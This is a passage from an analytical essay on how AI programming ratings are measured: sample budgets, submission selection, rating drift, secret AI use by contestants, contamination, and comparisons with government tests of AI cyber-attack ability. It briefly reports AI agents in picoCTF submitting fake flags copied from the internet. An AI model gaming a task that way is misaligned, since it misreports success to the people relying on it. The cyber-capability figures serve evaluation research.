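Zheng and colleagues recommend that researchers fix the order of submissions and the choice of contests, look for other factors that could distort the result, and run the test several times. Their results suggest that a report should also list every contest with its date and division, since a "Codeforces rating" can be based on ten Div. 2 rounds in one table and only Div. 1 rounds in another. The report should give the number of samples and submissions, the rule for ordering submissions, the time credited for a solution, the maximum length of an answer, and the standard error of the rating.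 Readers also need to know whether the programs were judged by Codeforces or with a private set of tests, and what rating the formula gives for first place and for solving nothing.

A developer that compares its model with a competitor's should test both on the same contests or say that it copied the competitor's figure from elsewhere. Qwen's program for *CodeElo* makes it easy for two laboratories to use the same contests, because it runs every eligible contest within a given range of contest numbers. However, they must apply for access to Qwen's submission system or build their own.

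The most useful addition would be the rating from each contest. Readers could then recalculate the average without the Div. 4 rounds, see how often a model reached the limit, and compare two models on the contests they share. This would take almost no extra work, because programs like inclusionAI's already record a rating for each contest and list the contests they skipped.

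## How much of a rating is bought with samples and time?

Some other developers generate far more than DeepSeek's 32 solutions per problem. OpenAI generated more than a thousand per problem to rate o3, and Nvidia has used up to 1,800 on a single olympiad problem. A human contestant usually writes one solution and repairs it if it fails. A model's rating therefore depends partly on how much computing its developer uses, and so does its score on a security test.

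### Choosing what to submit

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* shows the effect most clearly, because OpenAI added the pieces one at a time. Further training on programming problems turned o1, rated 1,673, into o1-ioi, rated 1,807. Discarding every program that failed the public tests, the few example inputs and outputs that come with each problem, raised the rating to 2,092. The full selection strategy raised it to 2,214. The extra training therefore added 134 points, and better selection of which programs to submit added another 407 without changing the model.

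In the full strategy, the model writes small programs that produce random test inputs, and the system runs all the candidate solutions on them. Solutions whose outputs match on every input go into the same group. The system scores each group, partly with a function trained to judge solution quality, and submits the best program from the best group. Each submission lowers its group's score, so the system doesn't use all its attempts on programs that make the same mistake.

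For o3, OpenAI dropped most of this machinery and kept a learned scoring function, which picked ten of the 1,162 samples for each problem. Problem 1919E, which has a rating of 2,600, shows how much that could matter. Only six of the 1,162 samples were correct. The chance that ten random picks include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − 6/1162)^10 = 0.05.

The scoring function put a correct program second, so o3 solved the problem after one failed submission. On problem 2002F2, however, seven samples were correct and the function ranked none of them in the top ten.

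OpenAI's appendix gives the number of correct samples for each of the 102 problems, so we can work out how o3 would have done with other budgets. The last column below is the contest rating at which the Elo curve predicts that many solved problems.

| What o3 submits for each problem | Problems solved | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 46 | 2,110 |
| Ten random samples | 62 | 2,530 |
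| Ten samples picked by the scoring function | 73 | 2,830 |
| All 1,162 samples | 79 | 3,000 |

(The first two rows are averages. The third rating differs from OpenAI's 2,724 because that figure comes from places in the contests, which also depend on speed and penalties.)

The same model on the same problems could therefore be rated a Master or close to a Legendary Grandmaster. The scoring function accounts for about 300 of those 900 points, which it gains on problems that o3 rarely got right. On 17 problems, at least one sample was correct but ten random picks would probably have missed it. The scoring function solved 11 of these, while random picks would have solved about two.

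Counting selection as part of a system's ability seems fair, since people also discard bad ideas before submitting. But the rating then describes o3 together with its scoring function and a thousand samples. Someone who asks o3 for a single program gets performance closer to that in the first row.

### What speed adds

A simulated contest also needs a rule for deciding when the model finished each problem. The real time depends on how many chips the developer has, because a model can work on every problem at once and generate all its samples in parallel. OpenAI reduced this advantage by giving o3 median human scores. It estimates that o3 would have received a higher rating based on its actual thinking time on a very large cluster.

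The standard scoring formula rewards speed. In a two-hour round, a contestant who solves a 1,500-point problem in minute 90 earns 960 points, while a model that solves it in minute 1 earns 1,494. The extra 534 points are worth more than an additional 500-point problem, although the model hasn't solved anything harder. Failed submissions matter much less. raoxj recalculated what an instant solver needs for a performance of 2,727 if it fails once on every problem. The hardest problem it needed stayed the same in all eight contests. In Codeforces Round 980 (Div. 1), for example, the chance it needed of solving the third problem rose only from 69% to 79%.

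o3 still had one smaller advantage in OpenAI's simulation, because it was told after each submission whether its program had passed the full set of tests. A human sees only the pretest result until the contest ends. OpenAI thinks this makes little difference in Div. 1, where pretests usually catch most errors.

### What the olympiads show

The International Olympiad in Informatics rewards repeated attempts more than Codeforces does. It splits each problem into subtasks, keeps a contestant's best result on each, and allows 50 submissions per problem.

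In 2024, o1-ioi competed under the human contestants' conditions and scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. It generated 10,000 candidates per problem and used the selection strategy to choose 50. Fifty random candidates would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI lifted the 50-submission limit and submitted all 10,000, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold. So the model had written programs good enough for a gold medal during the contest, but the selection strategy failed to pick them out. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with a very simple selection rule. It generated 1,024 samples and submitted the 50 that had used the most compute.

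Nvidia's results on the 2025 problems allow a more direct comparison of sampling and training. With one sample per problem, the smaller of its two models scored 130 points before contest training and 291 after. Without that training, it scored 272 with 200 samples per problem. The extra samples therefore raised the score almost as much as the training did, though the olympiad's rules would not allow that many submissions.

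The method that raised the trained model's score to 468 stays within the limit of 50 submissions. In each of five rounds, the model generates up to 200 solutions, and the system submits ten that are as different from one another as possible. Each later round starts with the subtask scores and three of the earlier solutions, so the model can work on the subtasks it hasn't solved. The score rose from 361 after the first round to 468 after the fifth. On problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the judge reveals only whether a program passed, the gains stopped sooner.

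Ginsburg's larger model went from 344 points to 502 over the same five rounds. It was 17 points behind the smaller model after one round and 34 ahead after five. Rankings made after one round and after five would both have been accurate, but they would have put the two models in opposite orders.

For the 2026 olympiad, Nvidia stored its model's numbers less precisely so that it could generate more samples. This cut the model's single-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it generate text 3.7 times as fast. The system ran on up to 760 high-end chips and produced as many as 1,800 solutions per problem. If these were about as long as the model's solutions to the 2025 problems, 1,800 of them would total roughly 150 million tokens.

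The 535.4 points came from one run, which the organisers did not supervise. Five later runs with the standard five-round method averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the lowest-scoring run would have finished about three points behind the best human. Ginsburg says the result compares systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

### Larger budgets in security tests

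The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found similar gains in simulated attacks. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The larger budget costs more but requires no additional skill from the person running the model. At 10 million tokens, the best model averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. If that model gained the full 59%, it would average about 15.6 steps with the larger budget.

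AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, reports a second set of tests, on shorter tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the last. Even so, a run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

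The cyber time horizon changes even more. It is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus Research's estimate of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at a 50% success rate. That was with 2 million tokens per task. With 10 million, the horizon was 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The Decoder doesn't say whether the larger budget also meant a second attempt at failed tasks, which would explain part of the gain.

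AISI's *More compute, more capability* similarly gives the best models a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, at an 80% success rate. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, because the longest task in the suite took an expert only 12 hours when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described it in May 2026. Still, both organisations' results imply that doubling the tokens lengthened the horizon by 55% to 70%.

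The harness can have a similar effect. Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. On these problems, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 0.56 hours by itself and 1.44 hours inside an agent harness. The harness raised Grok 4 Fast's horizon from 0.32 to 1.73 hours.

A low token cap can make a model fail a task it could otherwise complete. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan (2026) had GPT-5.2 write an exploit against a program protected by several layers of defence. The successful run used 50 million tokens, so the model would have failed under a cap of 2.5 million. The run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel.

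AISI knows that its 2.5-million cap leads it to underestimate what models can do. It keeps the cap so that it can compare models released at different times, and because recent models succeed so often without it that their horizons can't be calculated.

### Why a cheap check matters

More samples help only if something can pick out the correct ones. Of the 1,162 programs for problem 1919E, six were correct. Suppose a test passes all six but also some of the wrong ones. The table shows the chance that ten programs picked at random from those that pass will include a correct one.

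| Wrong programs that pass the test | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| All of them | 5% |
| One in 2 | 10% |
| One in 10 | 41% |
| One in 100 | over 99% |

A test that removes 99% of the wrong programs leaves about 18 programs, six of them correct, which practically solves the problem, while a test that removes only half of the wrong ones helps little. The test must also take little compute, because the system has to run it more than a thousand times.

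Programming contests are unusually good at supplying such tests. A model can run the public examples as often as it likes and make more of its own. On some problems, OpenAI saw o3 write a second program that tried every possibility. This program was far too slow to submit but easy to get right, and o3 used it to check the fast program's answers on small inputs.

Mathematical proofs have no equivalent unless someone writes them in a language that a computer can check. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an Nvidia system that wrote ordinary proofs for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and used a model to judge them. At the deadline, that judge and a separate jury of models both estimated a total of about 32 out of 42 points, but the official graders gave 30. The judge and the jury had both credited proofs for two problems on which the graders gave only one point each,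 so a second opinion from similar models did not catch the error.

Telling a model whether each answer is right can raise its score more than the extra attempts do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models answer the same question repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they weren't. Even the 9-point gain is a generous measure, because a question counted as solved if any answer was right, whether or not the model could have identified which. On three of the other four tests compared, this feedback made no clear difference to the final success rate.

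AISI's tests do not allow this comparison for security, because the models always learned whether they had succeeded. AISI still expects more computing to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit.

Searching for memory-safety flaws, such as the image program's missing size check, comes closest to contest conditions. An attacker with a copy of the program can feed it thousands of files and watch for a crash. A crash shows up quickly and is hard to mistake for normal behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the flaw is exploitable. An attacker can test an exploit by running it and checking that it does what it is meant to do. Heelan's target had to write a file, which a script can confirm without human judgement.

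Many other flaws cause no crash. For example, a shop's website might let customers see each other's invoices by changing a number in the address. The server reports no error, and no general-purpose test can detect the flaw, because recognising it requires knowing who is supposed to see which invoice. A thousand samples may then produce a thousand plausible reports for a person to read. Capture-the-flag challenges avoid this difficulty because finding the hidden string confirms success, so gains from larger budgets on such challenges may not carry over to a search for unknown flaws of this kind.

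The number of attempts is also limited when the target is a live system that belongs to someone else. A failed Codeforces submission costs 50 points, but a failed attack may alert the defenders and end the whole operation. If each attempt works with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker shut out with probability q, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If each attempt again has a 6 in 1,162 chance of success, an attacker who runs no risk of detection will eventually succeed. If 1% of failures get the attacker shut out, the chance of ever succeeding is 34%. If 10% do, it is 5%, about the same as with ten random submissions in the contest. Attackers can avoid much of this risk by practising on a private copy of the target, as a contestant tests a program before submitting it, but they can't practise the parts of an attack that depend on a network they have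 never seen.

Experiments with active defenders suggest that this matters in practice. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time in simulated networks with no active defender. Adding an AI defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines in one scenario. In another, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%. The figures don't separate the effect of noticing failed attempts from that of the defender's other actions, but they are a reason not to extend AISI's curves, which come from undefended networks, to defended ones.

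### When the two scores are comparable

A rating of 3,000 and a time horizon of three hours have no common unit, so we can't compare them directly. We can compare how the two scores rank a group of models, or check whether both rise when one model replaces another. These comparisons are informative only if the different models have the same budget of samples and time.

Mismatched budgets are easy to overlook. Nvidia's system may have used 150 million tokens on each olympiad problem, 60 times what AISI allows per task when it measures horizons. If the same system did very well on the olympiad and poorly on AISI's tasks, it might be less skilled at those tasks, or it might just have had too few tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models under the same rules and at matched budgets across a wide range, and reporting the whole curve instead of a single score. For comparisons with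 people, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, points out that both sides' spending has to be measured in the same unit, such as dollars.

Equal numbers of tokens don't quite make contest ratings and security tests comparable, because how the model spends the tokens also matters. Contest ratings usually come from many separate samples, while security tests tend to give a model one long run to explore and correct itself. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones at the same total cost. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate was 42% with one long run and 61% with ten short ones. On a small set of research-level mathematics problems, it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with the short runs. If that pattern holds more widely, a contest test with hundreds of samples may make older models look too strong,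 and a security test with one very long run may do the same for newer ones.

A fair comparison also has to match the checks available to the model. The best counterpart to a contest rating is a security task that the model can attempt on a private copy of the target, with an automatic test for success and the same number of official verdicts as in the contest. A gap between a contest rating and a score on a defended network would be hard to interpret, because the two differ in so much besides the required skill.

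Even with all this in place, testing at one budget is not enough to conclude that the model with the higher rating is also the better hacker. The two models should keep the same order at several budgets on both tests. Nvidia's two models would have failed that requirement on the contest results alone.

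## Does the same rating mean the same skill in different years?

Two ratings achieved with identical budgets may still not be comparable, because the scale may have shifted between the tests. OpenAI rated o3 at 2,724 on contests from December 2023 to August 2024, and DeepSeek rated V4-Pro at 3,206 on contests from May to November 2025. The 482-point difference measures progress only if a human rated 2,700 was about as good in 2025 as in 2024. The Elo formula doesn't guarantee this, because it uses only the differences between ratings.

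### How the scale drifts

When Codeforces introduced ratings in 2010, MikeMirzayanov adjusted the changes after each round so that the participants' total rating stayed the same. This hides any improvement that everyone shares. If the whole pool became much better over a year, the average rating would not change, and a rating of 1,900 would represent more skill than before.

Contestants joining or leaving can also move the scale. A new account counts as 1,400 in the calculations. If its owner performs at 1,100, they will lose about 300 points over their first rounds, and other contestants will gain those points without improving. Someone who climbs from 1,400 to 2,000 and then quits has the opposite effect, because they take away 600 points that came from other contestants.

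Codeforces has since changed its rules in ways that remove points. MikeMirzayanov's 2015 formula first sets the average change in a round to about −1, then subtracts up to ten more points from everyone if the top-rated participants would otherwise gain. *Codeforces rating deflation?* (BOOBA, 2020) lists five rounds in which the average change ranged from −0.8 to −10.6, about what the formula implies. Participants in the two divisions of Round 635 lost a combined 167,000 points.

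If 560 newcomers had each given up 300 points, they would have offset this seemingly rapid deflation. One reader replied that the ratings of top users had risen over the years. In May 2020, MikeMirzayanov also lowered the starting rating from 1,500 to 1,400 so that new accounts would add fewer points to the pool. If people who joined under the new rule eventually replaced everyone else, all ratings could end up 100 points lower for the same skill, with no change in the predictions.

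Few people have tried to measure the drift. A user called -is-this-fft- tested whether the many beginners who joined early in the pandemic had pushed up everyone else's ratings. The test covered people who had entered at least three contests in each of two months, one in autumn 2019 and one in spring 2020. Their ratings changed in much the same way in both months, so there was no sign of serious inflation. But a month is short, and the method can't separate drift from the effect of practice.

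A better test would use a player whose skill never changes, such as the programs on the chess site Lichess that play at a fixed strength. According to a forum post there, *Why is there rating deflation on Lichess*, three of these programs each lost more than 100 points in three years, so the rating scale must have shifted. Someone could test Codeforces the same way by running one stored AI model, with a fixed budget, on contests from successive years, though the model might have seen the older problems in training. If Codeforces ratings drift about as fast as Lichess ratings, ordinary drift explains only a small part of the 482 points.

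### Contestants who secretly use AI

Codeforces restricted the use of AI in rated rounds in September 2024. Under MikeMirzayanov's rules, contestants may have a model translate a problem, complete minor syntax or write simple boilerplate. They may not give it any part of the problem to get a solution, or ask it why a submission failed. The main evidence of cheating is still two contestants submitting matching code that nobody had published before the round. This check misses contestants whose model writes original code, and MikeMirzayanov admitted that the site cannot strictly enforce all its rules online.

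The effect on ratings depends on how strong the honest contestant or model is. Suppose 1,000 people rated 2,200 enter a Div. 1 round, but some secretly use a model that performs at 3,400. The table shows the performance rating that two other entrants could expect, calculated with the corrected equation for a contestant's place.

| Secret AI users among the 1,000 | Honest human at the 2,600 level | AI model at the 3,400 level |
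|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | 3,400 |
| 5 | 2,591 | 3,182 |
| 50 | 2,521 | 2,830 |

Five cheaters hardly affect the human, who would finish behind about 90 people anyway. The model would normally come second, but now it also loses to about half of the cheaters, who are using an equally strong model. The formula treats these losses as defeats by people rated 2,200 and takes more than 200 points off the model's rating.

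The distortion shrinks as the cheaters' ratings rise to match their results, because losing to someone rated 3,400 lowers a contestant's rating only slightly. But the points the cheaters gain come from other contestants. If 50 accounts in a pool of 1,000 climb from 2,200 to 3,400, they gain 60,000 points, and the other 950 people lose an average of 63 each. Codeforces can undo some of this by removing cheaters and recalculating the round.

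Pan and colleagues looked for signs of cheating in 336 rated contests from 2022 to 2025. Codeforces had removed 0.18% of participants in Div. 1, about ten times that share in Div. 2, and 2–3% in the two easiest divisions. These rates did not jump after the AI rule, but over the same period more contestants submitted solutions at almost perfectly regular intervals, and the share of accepted programs in Python rose. Neither change proves that anyone cheated, but both fit a spread of automated work that the official checks miss. A moderator at the Chinese site Luogu told Pan and colleagues of catching 200 AI users in one evening and seeing them return the next week with new accounts. New accounts distort ratings the most, because their ratings lag furthest behind what the model can do.

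Posts on Codeforces are more alarming, though most come from annoyed contestants. In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) describes moving from 3,141st to 3,017th when Codeforces removed cheaters from its year-end round. The 124 removed entrants were about 4% of those ranked above ink65536, a higher share than the average for any division in Pan and colleagues' data, but ink65536 only assumes that they had all used AI. In March, Vladosiya (2026) wrote for Codeforces, in *Why we won't revoke AhmetKaan ban*, that cheating had recently increased and that bans sometimes have to rest on warning signs, such as implausible speed, instead of proof. A contestant called DNR reported that AI had solved at least seven problems in a top-level round, enough for fourth place or better, and that AI users had beaten tourist in two Div. 1 rounds in a row. One commenter guessed that over a fifth of the top 100 in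 Div. 1 were cheating even after the removals.

A model's rank in such a round is partly a comparison with other models, possibly including copies of itself. OpenAI tested o3 on contests that ended before the rule existed, while DeepSeek used contests from a period when cheaters had stronger models. If cheating affected the comparison, it probably made V4-Pro look weaker, and the real improvement would be more than 482 points.

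### The same change in a security contest

Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, a student capture-the-flag competition with more than a million registered users. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of its records in *Skill or Shortcut?*. Unlike a rating, a picoCTF score is a total of points, so everyone's score can rise at once.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place |
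|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

In 2026, the top 50 teams all solved every challenge and differed only in speed. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five minutes. Across the whole field, the share of teams that solved a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to over 18%.

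The platform doesn't record which tools people use, but Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most likely cause. They argue that the challenges were no easier than before, and that leaked answers would have produced a late burst of solutions among weaker teams rather than a rush at the start. Some participants had clearly handed the work to AI agents, since they complained when their agents submitted fake flags from the internet.

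Another of their findings is weaker evidence. Among people who returned for a second competition, 84% improved their percentile before AI tools were common, and only 41% did after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that AI may have kept people from learning. But a percentile, like a rating, can fall even when someone learns a great deal, if the rest of the field improves faster. The earlier group also came entirely from 2021 and 2022, and picoCTF expanded its beginner track in 2022. If that brought in many more beginners, it would have raised the percentiles of those who returned.

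If picoCTF had used Elo ratings, the average rating would have barely changed in 2026. A developer who compared a model with "the average picoCTF team" would have been using a much harder standard than the year before, and the ratings would not have shown the change.

### Percentiles depend on who is counted

Developers often turn a rating into a percentile, which is easier to understand but requires them to choose which users to compare against. In one count of 89,352 active Codeforces users, a rating of 1,900 was at the 94th percentile, with about 5,400 users rated higher. Users counted as active if they had entered at least six contests, including one in the past six months. Those 5,400 users are about 0.3% of all 1.7 million registered accounts, so the same rating would be near the 99.7th percentile of all accounts if few inactive accounts were rated higher.

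The entrants in a single contest are another possible comparison group. In Round 635, their average rating was 1,377 in Div. 2 and 2,170 in Div. 1, according to BOOBA. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 1,900 has a 95% chance of finishing ahead of the average Div. 2 entrant but a 17% chance of finishing ahead of the average Div. 1 entrant.

OpenAI's o1-ioi shows how much a model's ranking depends on whom it is compared with. According to The Decoder, its basic rating of 1,807 put it ahead of 93% of competitors. A selection strategy raised that rating by 400 points, but even with it the model placed only in the 49th percentile at the 2024 informatics olympiad, where it was compared with students chosen to represent their countries.

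### The AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

The finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which the Japanese contest site AtCoder holds in Tokyo, are among the strongest comparison groups. Twelve people qualify for each of two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants look for exact solutions, as on Codeforces. In the heuristic division, they try to get the highest score on one open-ended problem, usually with no known perfect answer.

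An OpenAI model entered the heuristic final in 2025 and worked for ten hours without human help. It led for most of that time, but Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee known as Psyho, overtook it. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* gives the winning margin as 9.5%. The model finished ahead of the other human finalists, of whom there were ten according to Heise's *AI loses in coding duel*. A few months later, Sakana AI reported that its agent had beaten 804 people to win one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, spending $1,300 on computing.

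OpenAI returned in July 2026 and won both divisions. The heuristic division lasted two days with a break overnight, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). Contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions, and the final ranking used test inputs that they had not been scored on before. The organisers had picked a problem meant to favour humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score.

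The algorithm final lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists two problems worth 900 points each (A and B), one worth 1,500 (C) and two worth 2,500 each (D and E). OpenAI's system solved all five for 8,300 points, and the runner-up scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that no human solved C or E.

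Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness that let it use more compute and no internet access. So although it met the human finalists' time limit, it didn't compete with equal resources. OpenAI has stressed that it doesn't train its systems for particular competitions, although GovTech calls the 2025 entrant a custom model. If the 2026 system had no special training, its win is better evidence of general ability than a win by a system trained for contests would be.

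The scores also show that the problems were hard for different reasons. The runner-up's 4,300 points must have come from A, B and D, since no other combination of the problems that humans solved adds up to that. No human solved C, although it was worth 1,000 points less than D. The AI solved C quickly but took about three hours on D.

### When no human can beat the model

Neither final counted towards anyone's rating. Even if they had, ratings would have shown little of what happened because they depend only on places, so winning by 4,000 points has the same effect as winning by one. The same problem applies to Nvidia's system, which outscored the best human at the 2026 informatics olympiad.

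Suppose a model enters a contest against 12 humans who all have ratings of 3,500. If the results against each of them are independent, its chance of winning is:

| Model's true rating | Chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% |
| 4,500 | 96% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% |

Researchers would have to wait for a defeat to tell the second model from the third, and even the weaker of the two would lose only about once in 27 contests. The calculation also relies on the Elo formula at large rating gaps, where the formula is least reliable.

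The newest published Codeforces rating, 3,471 for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September 2026, is only 16 points above Google's figure from February. A list of the ten highest-rated humans in January 2025, stored with the forum question *Why did Codeforces change the initial rating from 1500 to 0?*, has jiangly at 3,977 and tourist at 3,815. Either model would have ranked eighth on that list. In a later list, tourist had fallen to 3,428 while the tenth-place rating had hardly changed, so "400 points below tourist" refers to a different rating in each list. Ratings this high may also partly reflect the upper limit in the developer's rating program.

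*LiveCodeBench Pro* rates models against problems, which does not require a human to beat the models. This method still needs problems that the models sometimes fail, and people's results cannot show how hard a problem is if nobody solved it. Contestants who use AI can also distort problem ratings. After Global Round 29, a contestant called SirOcylder complained that many accounts that otherwise struggled had solved one hard problem. If Codeforces counts such solutions, it rates the problem too low, and a model gets too little credit for solving it.

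Harder problem sets help for a while. Pan and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved only 5.9% of the hardest problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro* in 2025. Less than a year later, an OpenAI system was solving problems that no AtCoder finalist could solve. Heuristic problems stay useful for longer because they often have no perfect score to reach, but a 10% lead may take an hour's work to close on one problem and a week's on another.

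The remaining option is to rate models against one another. If model B beats model A in ten of 11 contests, the Elo formula puts B 400 points ahead, even if no human can beat either. In practice, many more contests would be needed, since winning nine contests instead of ten would cut that lead to 260. AtCoder's longer heuristic contests may provide a setting for such matches. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) announces plans for one division without AI and another that allows it. However, AtCoder has extended its AI ban to the top division of its regular contests because, as its *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1* explains, models can now solve many of the easier problems there.

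Ratings could also be more stable over time in a pool of models than in a pool of people. Stored models don't practise or quit, so including a few old ones, always run with the same budget, could keep the scale from drifting. Titles such as Grandmaster would lose their meaning on this scale, but a comparison with security scores needs only the order of the models and the distances between them.

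## Could the model have seen the answers before?

Even if models were rated against one another, a model might solve a problem because it had already read the answer. Codeforces keeps its problems and contestants' solutions online after each contest, and developers train their models on text from the web.

The training data may include the exact problem, or a close variant that has a different story but needs the same method. Both count as contamination. Training heavily on contest problems in general does not, since people practise too, and a rating earned through practice still measures contest skill. But all three make a high score weaker evidence of general skill, because a model that knows the material needs less ingenuity to get the same result.

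Ginsburg's olympiad models trained on 22,000 problems from online programming sites and from 16 families of competitions over two decades, and the smaller model trained on 1.2 million examples. Ginsburg removed the 2025 olympiad problems used as a test from the contest training, along with any duplicates. The models could still have read those problems earlier, in the general text that language models are first trained on.

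How much a model benefits from having seen an exact question depends on how often the question appeared in its training text. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had planted test questions in a model's training text. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. The experiment used quiz questions rather than programming problems, but popular contest problems also have many copies online.

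### Before and after the cut-off

A model's training cut-off is the date its training data ends. If the model does much better on contests from before that date than on later ones, contamination is an obvious possible explanation. In March 2023, Horace He tweeted that GPT-4 had solved all ten of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had seen the answers to 8,116 Codeforces problems. Both models had a training cut-off of September 2021. Newer problems might be harder, so the researchers also counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. Among problems from before the cut-off, GPT-4 did better on those with more mentions, even after allowing for difficulty. The odds of passing a test rose by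 4.5% for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count. Among problems from after the cut-off, the effect was zero, as one would expect if GPT-4 had learned from the GitHub material during training.

The evidence for GPT-3.5 is weaker because the margins of error for its effects before and after the cut-off (2.5% and 1.4%) overlap. Those margins are probably also too narrow, since the calculation treats each test of a program as a separate trial, although a wrong program tends to fail many tests at once.

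On Project Euler, the effect for GPT-4 was about ten times as large, at 47.8%. Neither model solved any of the 73 problems from after the cut-off. Roberts and colleagues asked only for the final answer to Project Euler problems, usually a single number, which is much easier to memorise than a program.

These models are now old, and later work has shown that a drop in scores after the cut-off is weak evidence of memorisation by itself. Zhang and Stadie tested five recent models on forecasting questions about events after the models' cut-offs, so the models could not have memorised any outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, because a model's general knowledge goes out of date.

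For programming, Zhang and Stadie used LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated problems from Codeforces, AtCoder and the practice site LeetCode. They compared each model with control models whose training cut-offs came after the last problem. Suppose a model solves 50% of the problems from just before its cut-off and 35% of those from just after, while the controls go from 60% to 54%. Judging by the controls, the later problems were about 6 points harder, which leaves 9 points of the model's 15-point drop unexplained. The actual unexplained drops were 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and neither model had a significant jump at any of the other dates.

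Nine percentage points can make a large difference to a rating. In o3's results, a rise of about 16 percentage points in the share of problems solved raised the implied rating by 420. At that rate, nine percentage points would add about 240 rating points.

The same test found no jump for two newer models, GPT-5-Mini and Kimi K2, though its margins of error allow for a jump of about seven points. DeepSeek-V3 had its clearest jumps two and three months before its stated cut-off, which could mean that its training data included some contests from that spring. The test did not work for GPT-5 because its scores and the controls' scores changed too differently over time. *InteractBench* (2026) also found no sudden drop for six recent models, but each point on its curves averages all problems from a given year onwards, which would smooth out a drop.

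A test can be contaminated even if the curve is flat. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on the newer problems in their original wording, but this pattern disappeared in the reworded set, probably because the models no longer recognised the old problems. Rewording may therefore reduce the inflation, but it also removes the drop in scores that people use to detect it.

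The effect of having seen a similar problem is harder to study, because most contest problems resemble an earlier one. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) made 598 variants of known problems for *AlgoBench*, changing each one so that the original solution no longer works. For example, a program can quickly add up any stretch of a list if it has stored running totals, but if the numbers keep changing, those totals go out of date and the program needs another method. Five older models solved 85.1% of the original problems but only 53.6% of the variants, and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 still dropped by 33.3%.

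Some of this drop may be because the variants are harder. But some of the wrong programs reused the original method, and GPT-4o did this more often when it was given the original problem. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before writing code raised its score on the variants from 44.3% to 81.8%, so it could often find the new method but tended not to unless asked to reason first.

### Defences and their gaps

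Codeforces has an advantage over fixed tests because it keeps adding new problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* uses only contests held after the models' training data ends. OpenAI also searched for the test problems using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so similar texts get similar lists. Such a search can find a reworded problem that a search for matching words would miss. But people often post solutions without the problems, as Roberts and colleagues point out, and a search for a problem's text may miss those solutions. It may also miss a problem that has an unrelated story but needs the same trick.

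Another defence is to refresh the test continually. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues collect problems during contests, before any solutions or discussions appear online. The problems are therefore new when collected, but a model trained six months later may have seen them.

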